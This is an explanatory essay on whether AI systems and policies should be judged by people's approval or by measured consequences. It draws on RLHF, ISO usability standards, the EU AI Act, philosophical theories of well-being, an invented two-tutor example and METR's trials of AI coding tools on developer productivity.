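# Human judgement or measured consequences: what makes an AI system or policy good?

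## What is being compared when human judgement is set against consequences?

People can judge a technology, service or policy by asking those it affects what they think of it and how it makes them feel, or by finding out what it does, such as whether patients recover, pupils learn or fewer cars crash. In human-centred evaluation, the final test of whether a system is good is the judgement or feeling of the people concerned. Consequence-based evaluation instead uses what the system causes over time, whether or not anyone notices or approves.

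Human judgement and measured consequences often agree. A route planner that gets drivers home sooner usually pleases them too. But a patient with a cold may prefer the doctor who prescribes an antibiotic, although antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds, and a student may resent the teacher she learns most from. Deciding which test to trust in such cases is harder than it may seem, because "judgement against consequences" covers several different disagreements.

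AI has made this a practical question, because companies that run AI systems collect approval on a large scale and also track what people do. Approval here means any favourable verdict by a user or rater, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices suggest they want a revealed preference. The two can conflict in the same person. She might say in a survey that she wants to spend less time on her phone, then open the same app forty times that day.

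Developers also train systems on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a language model's answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the preference model. This tunes the language model partly towards answers that raters like when they read them.

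### "Human-centred" in design standards and EU law

Designers use the phrase "human-centred" in a wider sense than its suggestion that people's feelings decide. Their reference text is *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), part 210 of a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. The standard defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability.

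Usability is the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve those goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which their physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. An observer can measure much of effectiveness and efficiency by timing users and checking their results, without asking how they feel. A tax program could satisfy its users and still be ineffective if it produced incorrect returns.

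Part 11 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) treats usability as an outcome of use and expressly not as an attribute of the product. An outcome is any state of affairs that follows from using a system, intended or not. The standard places "avoidance of harm from use" alongside usability, and defines harm as negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment. The person harmed may be the user or anyone else with a stake. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because the standard also addresses effects on people whom designers would not normally count as users.

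Users' opinions are important evidence. ISO calls feedback from users "a critical source of information", and designers consult users to find out whether a design meets the requirements. But the definition of usability leaves a large decision to whoever applies it, because they must first specify the goals. A tutoring program meant to help students pass mathematics should be tested differently from one meant to give them a pleasant hour.

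European law uses a similar term. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, aims to encourage the adoption of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting people's health, safety and basic rights from the harm that AI systems can do, according to the European Commission's *Article 1*. Lawmakers explained the term a little further in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They wrote that AI should be a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*).

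Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from happiness in the everyday sense, which is often a passing contentment, and from moral value. Giving money to charity, for example, may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. Theories differ on whether well-being consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods such as friendship. A law that aims at well-being therefore does not make the user's satisfaction the test unless we also assume that well-being is nothing more than satisfaction.

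The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and restated its "human-centric" aim, added a ban that covers AI systems intended to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The user of such a system may be entirely satisfied with it, but lawmakers banned it for what it does to the person depicted. Human judgement still matters, though it is the depicted person's judgement rather than the user's, because that person's explicit and informed consent takes an image outside the ban. This consent does more than indicate whether harm has occurred, since it is part of what makes an image lawful rather than abusive.

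### What consequentialists hold

Consequentialism is a family of theories in moral philosophy about what makes acts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes its most prominent form as the view that an act's moral rightness depends only on the consequences of that act, or of something related to it, such as a general rule. Rival theories, called deontological, hold that other things can matter directly. For a deontologist, having promised to do something can itself make it wrong to back out. The classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who were consequentialists, would judge the broken promise by its effects on people.

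This claim is much stronger than an evaluator needs. Someone who thinks promises must be kept whatever the consequences can still judge a tutor by exam results. The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) reports that some philosophers argue every plausible moral theory can take a consequentialist form, if the value of an outcome can depend on whose act caused it. If they are right, we can learn little about how to assess anything from the label "consequentialist" alone.

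Consequentialism also does not specify which consequences are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas is absurd, but can reasonably be called consequentialist. To judge whether an act is right, one must add a theory of value. Bentham and his successors added hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. For a hedonist consequentialist, feelings are the consequences that matter, so her theory does not support the popular contrast between soft feelings and hard consequences. She can accept judging a system by how people feel, but might object that a satisfaction survey was taken too early, left out some of the people affected, or recorded their feelings badly.

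Calling something a consequence of a system also involves comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. The system's effect is the difference between the two. If pupils score 65 with a tutor and would have scored 65 without one, the tutor has had no effect on their marks, even if 65 is a good score. Some consequentialists likewise compare the whole world that follows an act with the whole world that would have followed from not doing it. Only one of those worlds happens, so anyone who claims an effect has to estimate the other.

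Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's actual or expected consequences determine if it is right. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager who has asked for help. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences are what matter, though some who accept this add that nobody should blame her. If expected consequences matter instead, she acted rightly, because the likely result was good. Others judge an act by the consequences the person could have foreseen. By that standard, a father who fails to notice that a hamburger is rotten and feeds it to his children acts wrongly, even though he foresaw no harm.

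Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, an essay on a personal website, describes a choice between two medical procedures. The first always causes 10 minutes of pain. The second causes no pain nine times in ten and 20 minutes of pain otherwise. The expected pain of the second is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so it looks clearly better, but one time in ten it will turn out 10 minutes worse. For the same reason, whether a company was right to release an AI system is a separate question from whether the system did good, and a bad result does not by itself show that the decision was bad.

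### Criterion and evidence

Consequentialists have long separated what makes an act right from how a person should choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to choose may be to buy an index fund and never calculate returns. Bentham likewise did not expect people to add up pleasures and pains before every moral judgement.

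The same separation applies to evaluation. A criterion is what makes an outcome good, while evidence helps us find out whether it is good. An evaluator who thinks that only consequences matter may still ask users what they think, because users often know things about the consequences that nobody else does. She treats their judgement as evidence. Another evaluator may hold that a system is good for people because they judge it so, which makes their judgement the criterion. The two can run identical surveys without discovering that they disagree until the results conflict with some other measure. The first evaluator can then discount the survey, because evidence can mislead. The second can discount it only by showing that people did not really hold the view they reported.

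Measurements of results are usually evidence as well. A proxy is something people measure in place of what matters because it is easier to observe. An exam score is a proxy for what a pupil knows, and a thumbs-up can be a proxy for whether a response helped.

### Two tutors

In an invented example, a school tries out two AI mathematics tutors. It randomly assigns 100 pupils to each, so that the groups are alike at the start, and records four averages.

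| Measure | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' rating in the session (out of 5) | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Pupils' rating after the exam (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Exam score (out of 100) | 61 | 68 |
| Pupils continuing the subject a year later | 40% | 30% |

Tutor A has the better early rating and the better long-run enrolment, while tutor B has the better late rating and the better marks. Each tutor does better on one judgement and one consequence, so choosing between judgement and consequences does not show which tutor is better. To answer that, the school must settle who judges, when they judge, what they know at the time, and whether their judgement is evidence of a good result or is what makes the result good.

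Pupils gave both sets of ratings. Their parents, who care about the grade, might have scored the tutors differently, and so might the teacher who takes the class next year. The averages also don't show how much the pupils disagreed. A 3.9 could come from a hundred mildly pleased pupils, or from some who were very happy and others who were very unhappy.

Timing matters just as much, for both ratings and results. The same pupils rated the tutors twice on the same scale, and between the two ratings tutor A fell by 0.8 of a point and tutor B rose by 0.3, which reversed their order. A school that measures results only up to the day of the exam will prefer B on those results, while one that waits a year has a reason to prefer A. Philosophers face a similar choice with well-being, which can be assessed at a moment or across a whole life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

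The change in ratings could reflect the passage of time, the pupils' learning their marks, or both. The school could separate these effects by showing some pupils a mock result during the session, or by asking others again a month later but before the marks came out. Information can reverse a preference without any delay. In a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person reaches for a glass of acid believing it is beer, and needs only one fact to change his mind. Philosophers sometimes appeal to idealised judgement, the judgement a person would make if fully informed and reasoning well. The later rating falls short of that because a pupil who has seen her mark still does not know what mark she would have got with the other tutor.

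How much weight the ratings deserve depends on what the school takes them to measure. If it reads the 4.6 as evidence of learning, it should give the figure little weight once the exam scores arrive, because the pupils' impression has turned out to be a poor guide. If it values the children's enjoyment of the hour for its own sake, the 4.6 still counts, because no exam result can show that they didn't enjoy it. The enrolment figure can also be read in more than one way. A's pupils may have come to like mathematics, or a flattering tutor may have left them with too high an opinion of their ability, in which case some of the 40% have made a mistake.

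If the school sets the ratings aside and counts only exam scores and enrolment, it still has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Across 100 pupils, B produces 700 more marks and A produces 10 more pupils who carry on. B is better if one continuing pupil is worth less than 70 marks, and A is better if one is worth more, but the table doesn't set that rate. People who accept every figure in the table can therefore still disagree about which is better. A parent who needs her son to pass this summer has good reason to pick B, while a head of department with an empty advanced class has good reason to pick A. A hedonist would want to know how the pupils felt over the whole year and afterwards, which nobody recorded.

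## Does a person's own judgement make an outcome good for them?

Suppose a pupil says that her year with tutor B was good for her. She could be mistaken if her judgement is evidence that the year was good for her, but nobody can correct her if her judgement is what makes it so. Philosophers of well-being disagree over which it is, and an evaluator would measure quite different things depending on the answer.

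Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, separates enumerative theories, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good. Two people can both list pleasant experiences as good but give different reasons, one that they are pleasant and the other that people want them. A person's judgement makes an outcome good for her only if it is part of the reason the outcome is good for her.

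The most direct view that bases a person's good on her own judgement holds that things are good for her because she judges them to be. Kelley calls this view "judgment subjectivism" and objects that it gives the wrong result for welfare nihilists, people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. A nihilist with toothache doesn't judge that the pain is bad for him, but it surely is. A wince expresses a feeling or an aversion, so a defender who cited the nihilist's wincing as evidence that he does judge the pain bad would be moving to a different theory, based on feelings or aversions rather than judgement.

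### Pleasure and its judges

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Much of the view's appeal is that it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never got any enjoyment from it. Bentham valued an experience by its duration and intensity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which makes an hour of pleasure at intensity 6 worth two hours at intensity 3.

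A hedonist evaluating the tutors would ask pupils how they felt at many moments during the year and add up the answers, counting pain as negative. She judges the outcome by these feelings, so she would treat a pupil's later judgement of them only as evidence. She would rely less on a single rating at the end of the year, because a pupil can remember a dull term as a happy one.

Adding up pleasure in this way has the odd result that an oyster's life, if long enough, is better than a human's. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soul waiting to be born can choose a fulfilling human life of 80 years or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, it totals 8,000 units, and an oyster that enjoys one unit a year exceeds that total after 8,000 years. Some hedonists accept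 that the oyster's life would then be better, but many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

Mill tried to avoid the result by adding quality to duration and intensity. He argued that some pleasures are better by nature, and that we can tell which by asking "competent judges", people who have experienced both kinds. If they prefer reading Shakespeare to any amount of animal pleasure, the pleasure of reading is the higher one. An evaluator applying this test to the tutors would have pupils use both before comparing them.

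The judges in Mill's test could be detecting which pleasure is better, or making it better by preferring it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, presents the test as an inspiration for later philosophers who take the second view. They hold that if a person is fully acquainted with her options, her preference determines which is better for her, whatever else is true of them. The first reading fits better with Mill's hedonism. If a pleasure were better merely because the judges preferred it, its value would come from their preference rather than from its being a pleasure.

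Mill appealed to judgement again in *Utilitarianism*, when he tried to show that happiness is desirable. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that similarly the sole evidence that something is desirable is "that people do actually desire it". Critics reply that the comparison fails because "visible" means "can be seen", while "desirable" means "worth wanting". In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) credits Sidgwick with the correction that what we desire may differ from what we have reason to desire.

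Mill can call desire "evidence" of value without claiming that it makes things valuable. The problem is that he calls it the "sole" evidence possible. One person's desires might still conflict with other people's, but if everyone wanted something worthless, nothing outside desire could show that it was worthless. In practice, this comes close to making desire the criterion of value.

### The experience machine

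In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she found most valuable or enjoyable for the rest of her life. She might believe she was writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She would not know she was on the machine, and it would never break down.

If a life's value to the person living it depends only on how it feels, someone with an ordinary mix of good and bad days would be better off on Nozick's experience machine. Most people who consider the case don't think so. If they are right, something besides experience must matter to how well a life goes. Nozick suggested that we want to do certain things and be a certain way, and that the machine would confine us to a man-made reality.

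The experience machine argument works only if people are answering a question about their own well-being. A mother who refuses to plug in because her children need her is answering a different question, since she may think she would be better off on the machine. The case is also a problem for anyone who treats a user's approval as the final test. A person on the machine would sincerely rate her life five out of five every day, so anyone who thinks she is missing something must deny that her rating settles how good her life is for her.

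Hedonists can explain why the experience machine repels us even if hedonism is true. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a game or a book. Someone who believes that reading and friendship matter in their own right will probably enjoy them more. Hedonism would therefore give us good reason to hold such beliefs even if they are false, and they may be why we are reluctant to plug in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the hedonist's strongest argument and warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine.

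Another reply is that people dislike the machine because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living on a machine all along, and to choose between staying and leaving for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those real lives, roughly half chose to stay. If people cared above all about contact with reality, we would expect far more of them to leave.

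This weakens Nozick's argument, because some of the reluctance to plug in probably comes from attachment to the familiar. It gives less support to hedonism, because someone who stays to keep her friends, even after learning that they are simulated, also cares about something other than her future pleasure.

### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists can explain what goes wrong on the machine. A woman who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants if she only seems to be writing one. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest form of the view, that getting what we want is good in itself for us and that stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled if the thing the person wants actually happens, even if she feels nothing and never finds out.

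A desire theorist's evaluation therefore differs from a satisfaction survey. A man who wants his messages to stay private might give his messaging app five stars while the company secretly sells his messages. He feels satisfied, but he has not got what he wants. To evaluate the app, a desire theorist must find out what the man wants and then check what the company does with his messages.

Economists helped popularise this theory. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A.C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted in states of consciousness. They could not measure these states directly, so Pigou proposed using money as a measure, with people's desires as the link between the two. Later economists dropped the underlying feelings and treated satisfying preferences as welfare itself rather than as evidence of it. John Harsanyi wrote that the "ultimate criterion" of what is good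 for someone can only be his own wants and preferences.

Desire theory can account for much of what its rivals call good. For example, it can explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for all of us, since almost everyone wants them. Heathwood argues that if someone truly had no interest in friendship or knowledge, it would be at least as plausible that they did him no good as that they did.

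The first objection concerns desires that seem bad for the people who have them. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong craving every morning. Supplies are free and unlimited, and going without causes severe suffering. If each fulfilled desire improves a life, a person could improve hers by becoming addicted and then satisfying 365 strong cravings a year. On the same assumption, an app would benefit its users if it taught them to crave notifications and then satisfied the craving.

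Desire theorists can answer that wants about one's life as a whole should take priority. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so the cravings count for little. But a person may know too little to have sensible wants about her whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can either stay or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay because he has no idea what either job would be like, although he might have a better life outside. Many desire theorists respond by counting only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated the facts.

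Heathwood thinks that some of these cases need no such repair. A man longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would be bad for him overall, because the reaction would frustrate many of his other desires, such as his wish to go hiking. But eating a pie he badly wants can still be good in itself for him. This reply works because eating the pie would frustrate his other desires, so it helps less with the monk, whose wants may never conflict.

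There are also people who want pointless things for their own sake. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists having a saucer of mud, counting the blades of grass along a street, and switching on as many radios as possible. Intuitively, getting these things would not benefit the person at all. A desire theorist can insist that it would, and that we are bothered by the ugliness or waste. A deeper worry is that we usually want things because we think they are good. If so, it is strange to explain their goodness by our wanting them.

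Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, contrasts two views of aversion. If someone hates cats, a theorist might say that not having a cat is good for her, or that having one is bad for her. Subjectivists, who explain a person's good by her attitudes, have recently moved towards the second view. An evaluator who follows them would record what people are averse to as well as what they want. An evaluator who asked only which wishes a system had met would miss the harm it did to people who hated using it.

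### Satisfaction with one's life

Researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10. According to life-satisfaction theories, being satisfied in this way is what makes a person's life go well. These theories give a person's overall judgement a more central role than hedonism or the simplest desire theories do. Each person decides how to weigh work against family, for example, so philosophers and economists don't have to choose the weights.

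Many people seldom judge their life as a whole until a researcher asks, yet it would be odd if their lives had gone neither well nor badly until then. Their answers can also depend on what they compare their lives with. Two people with the same income, health and friendships may rate their lives a 6 and an 8 because one compares himself with his brother and the other compares herself with her grandparents. She is better off than he is if their own judgements determine how well off they are, but if those judgements are only evidence, the evaluator has a reason to ask what comparison each person made.

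*Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that life-satisfaction theories are the same as desire theories about one's life as a whole, because being satisfied with one's life is having the overall life one wants. If that is right, the objection based on the monk applies to them too, since he could rate his life a 9 without knowing what he had missed.

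### Goods that do not depend on being wanted

Objective-list theorists hold that several things improve a life and that pleasure and fulfilled desire don't account for all of them. Parfit helped make this the standard third option alongside hedonism and desire theories. Reichlin gives a typical list: health, knowledge, autonomy, achievement, friendship and aesthetic experience. An evaluator using this list would test the pupils' knowledge and check whether they had friends and how far they could direct their own work. Their ratings would help her, but she would still count knowledge as good for a pupil who was bored.

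In support of this view, Fletcher has argued that people name things like health, friendship and knowledge when they say what they ultimately want for those they love. They don't assume that these all come down to one value, or that they matter only because their loved ones want them.

Critics ask why some goods belong on the list and others don't. Theorists themselves disagree about play, religion and virtue. Reichlin answers with a five-part test of whether something is desirable:

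- most people want it most of the time;
- most who obtain it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before;
- the satisfaction lasts;
- people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it;
- they miss it deeply if they lose it.

Revenge fails this test because its satisfaction is brief. Healthy people rarely think about their health, but it passes because they notice its value when they fall ill.

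These conditions rely heavily on what people want, enjoy and regret, but Reichlin denies that desires make anything good. He argues that desires reveal a value grounded in human nature, and that they can mislead, as when many people badly want something and are disappointed when they get it. Widespread desire is therefore evidence that something is good. But he also says that desirability makes the goods on the list good, and that anything that meets the five conditions is desirable. Unless human nature explains why friendship benefits us, his account uses most people's attitudes, instead of the individual's own, as the criterion for what is good for that individual.

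Critics also call objective lists élitist, because a theorist may declare something good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. One answer is to choose goods that involve the person's own attitudes. Fletcher's list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and nobody can have a friend without caring about someone. Another answer is to accept the charge but point out that an élitist theory can still be true.

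### Contentment with deprivation

People can come to want less because they have little. Jon Elster, a social and political theorist, described this in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is available without the person deciding to change them. He distinguished these from the results of deliberately training oneself to want less, as some Buddhists and Stoics do.

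The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live in lasting poverty or subjection may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Their deprivation may then hardly appear in any measure that relies on pleasure or desire. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in an Indian village who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think differently. Sen and Nussbaum proposed looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly and move about freely.

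The same difficulty could arise with a medical chatbot in a town that has never had a doctor. Its users might rate it highly because they expect so little, while patients elsewhere might give a better chatbot a lower rating.

Some philosophers object that the label "adaptive" is disrespectful. A woman who keeps to a restrictive custom may know exactly what she gives up by doing so and have judged that she would lose more by leaving her family. An outsider who discounts her preference treats her as if she had been fooled. Everyone's wants also adapt. A runner who stops hoping for an Olympic medal and takes up coaching may be adjusting sensibly, so the fact that a preference has adapted cannot be enough to discredit it.

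This objection is stronger against overriding people than against the claim that they lack something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that malnutrition is bad for a contented person and also that nobody may force help on her. The objection does show that an evaluator needs more than a theory of hidden deprivation and must find out whether the woman had other options and knew about them. The woman herself is often the best person to ask.

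The villagers in Nussbaum's example changed their own minds, so nobody had to overrule them. This suggests that judgement can remain the criterion if we count the judgement people would reach under better conditions, since their present judgements can be wrong.

### Imagining a better judge

Philosophers have described those conditions in several ways. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine every experience vividly, has no special interests or passions, and is consistent. Firth wanted an impartial judge of right and wrong, but impartiality is less useful for deciding whether a particular person should learn the piano, because the answer depends partly on her tastes.

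Theories of well-being therefore usually start with the person herself and imagine that she knows more. Sidgwick imagined a person with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like. But the better-informed person may be too different from the real one. Heathwood takes an example from James Griffin, who doesn't like caviar but might want it if he fully appreciated its taste. Giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, because his palate is untrained.

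Peter Railton argued instead that what matters is what a fully informed version of a person would want for her as she actually is. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. His informed counterpart would know that he is dehydrated and want him to drink clear fluids instead. Similarly, Griffin's informed self could enjoy caviar but advise against serving it to Griffin.

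But the adviser must care about the person, since an informed self might feel contempt for her ignorant original and wish her ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only to advance the person's well-being, but Heathwood objects that the account is then circular, because it defines what is good for her as whatever someone who wants what is good for her would want.

Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He recognised that this leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. He took conditions to be ideal when we imagine the thing accurately and completely. Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, set a stricter condition in his account of right action. His ideal agent deliberates by valid principles of reason, which might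 include a principle that relieving someone's pain is desirable. Smith accepted that if no such principles are valid, then strictly speaking no act is right in his sense.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, extended idealised judgement from one person to humanity by proposing coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI system. Developers would build the system to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act where those predicted wishes agreed. The system would act on verdicts that nobody has given, so, unlike with a thumbs-up, there would be no actual judgement to check the prediction against.

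### Why idealise?

The philosopher David Enoch asks what justifies replacing a person's actual desires with ideal ones. Sobel explains this challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. We charge its battery and clean its mechanism to make it more accurate, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, charging the battery could not make it more accurate. Likewise, we have an obvious reason to improve a person's judgement if it tracks an independent fact about what is good for her. That reason disappears if her desires make things good for her. The theorist can go back to actual desires, but then has to accept results such as the monk's choice.

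Sobel replies that the person does have independent facts to learn, which are facts about what the options are like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate and taste the flavours in different orders. These steps give her an accurate impression of each flavour without presupposing that one already is, or ought to be, her favourite. Similarly, a person who wants to marry her school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Her informed desires are more truly for what she would get.

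This answer justifies giving the judge more information, such as telling the monk about life as a gardener. It does not explain why an ideal judge should also be calm, free of malice, or more like the person she wishes to be, since she needs none of these to have an accurate impression of gardening. Theorists who add these conditions need another reason, and the obvious candidate is an independent standard of value. Enoch allowed an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and many who idealise present their accounts that way.

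A single mind may be unable to have perfect information. In earlier work, Sobel gave the example of first kisses. To compare all her possible first kisses, a person would have to experience many of them, but after the first she could no longer know what it is like to have never kissed anyone.

Different ways of informing a person may also give different answers about what is good for them. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to move abroad. One version of her first imagines living through the move, comes to prize her independence, and then considers her parents' old age. Another first imagines caring for her parents and then considers the move. Both end up with the same facts, but they may want different things for her. Since their judgement is supposed to be what makes one choice better for her, we can't settle the disagreement by asking which version is right.

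If she chooses between the procedures herself, she relies on her present view of how to deliberate, which may be as confused as her view of the move. Idealising was partly meant to avoid relying on such views. If she asks an improved version of herself to choose, she first has to say which procedure improved that version. She also can't justify a procedure by the fact that the person it produces approves of it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test.

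Perhaps all reasonable procedures lead to the same judgement, although nobody has shown this. Partial agreement is more likely and would still be useful. Both versions of the nurse might reject a job at a clinic that kept her passport, even if they disagreed about going abroad. Idealised judgement could then rule out some outcomes without ranking the rest.

### Does the good have to engage the person?

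Theorists do this because they want to keep a link between a person and her good. Railton held that something can be valuable for a person only if it connects with what would appeal to her if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint. It is the basis of the main objection to lists that count knowledge or friendship as good for a person even if she could never care about either. It also raises a difficulty for theories that idealise a person's judgement, because a sufficiently improved version of her might care about things that don't interest her as she is.

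It is unclear when a good must attract someone to satisfy the resonance constraint. A boy of sixteen who wants to leave school sees nothing attractive in a qualification, but at thirty he will be very glad to have one. If a good must attract him when he chooses, staying on is not good for him, even though it will fulfil more of his desires over his life. A desire theorist could hardly accept that. If a good need only attract him when he benefits, hedonism can usually meet the constraint too, because people nearly always like their own pleasures. Either way, resonance gives the desire theory less of an advantage over its rivals than its defenders suppose.

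A similar question is whether each particular benefit must appeal to the person. A woman who has loved learning all her life may read an encyclopedia entry while she has flu and feel nothing. It seems too strict to say that what she learnt did her no good. A looser constraint would require only that she care about knowledge in general, or be capable of caring about it.

Resonance can also be necessary without being enough. On a hybrid theory, goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them, but wanting something does not by itself make it a good. The pupil's judgement would then be part of what made her year with tutor B good for her, but she could still be wrong about the year, for example if she believed she had learnt mathematics when she had learnt none. Her exam score would not show that the year had been good for her either, if she had learnt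 a great deal but could never come to care about it.

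## Can people tell whether a system has helped them?

A pupil may think she has learnt mathematics when she has learnt none, and an exam can reveal her mistake. Researchers can find out how common such mistakes are by asking people what a system did for them and measuring its effect separately. To measure the effect, they need to estimate what would have happened without the system, so they usually decide at random who uses it, or for which tasks. With enough people or tasks, any large difference in results is then probably due to the system.

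People can be wrong about how long a job took or how much skill they gained. But their own report is usually the best evidence anyone could have of whether a lesson bored them or a treatment hurt.

### Time saved

Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers can tell if AI tools save them time at work. In their study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, on open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

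For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers who could use it mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the leading models. Before the toss, developers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to save 24% of the time, and after the study they believed it had saved 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

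The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer. The slowdown may therefore have been as small as 2%, but that is still far from a saving of 20%.

The developers in the trial recorded how long they spent on each task, but they misjudged how those times compared with working without AI. Nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer who says that AI saved her half an hour is guessing how long the work would have taken without it. METR had a better basis for comparison, because the coin toss had produced a set of similar tasks that developers did without AI. The recorded times may also contain errors, but people who believe that AI saves time have no obvious reason to add minutes to the tasks they did with it.

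The study included only sixteen developers, and they were working on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI tools might still be useful in other settings, and that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time.

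| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, although both intervals include no effect. METR calls the signal unreliable, mainly because of who took part and what they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

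Holding back tasks from a study can change the measured benefit of AI a great deal. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one job that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If she submits only the ten short jobs, AI appears to save her 5% of her time. Across all eleven, it would cut 40 hours to 21, a saving of almost half. One developer told METR that they avoided submitting this kind of long job for fear of having to do it by hand.

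METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The missing developers may have been right about AI, but METR cannot check because they declined to work without it.

Their refusal is a revealed preference for AI tools. A developer clearly values the tools if she turns down paid work on tasks she chose herself because she would have to do half of them without AI. But she may value them because they make work more pleasant. One of the original developers, who hesitated to take part again, told METR, "I really like using AI!"

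In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said they were working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three versions of a question about how much more value they were producing, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Speed and value can differ because people change what they work on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but gain little because the project hardly needed one.

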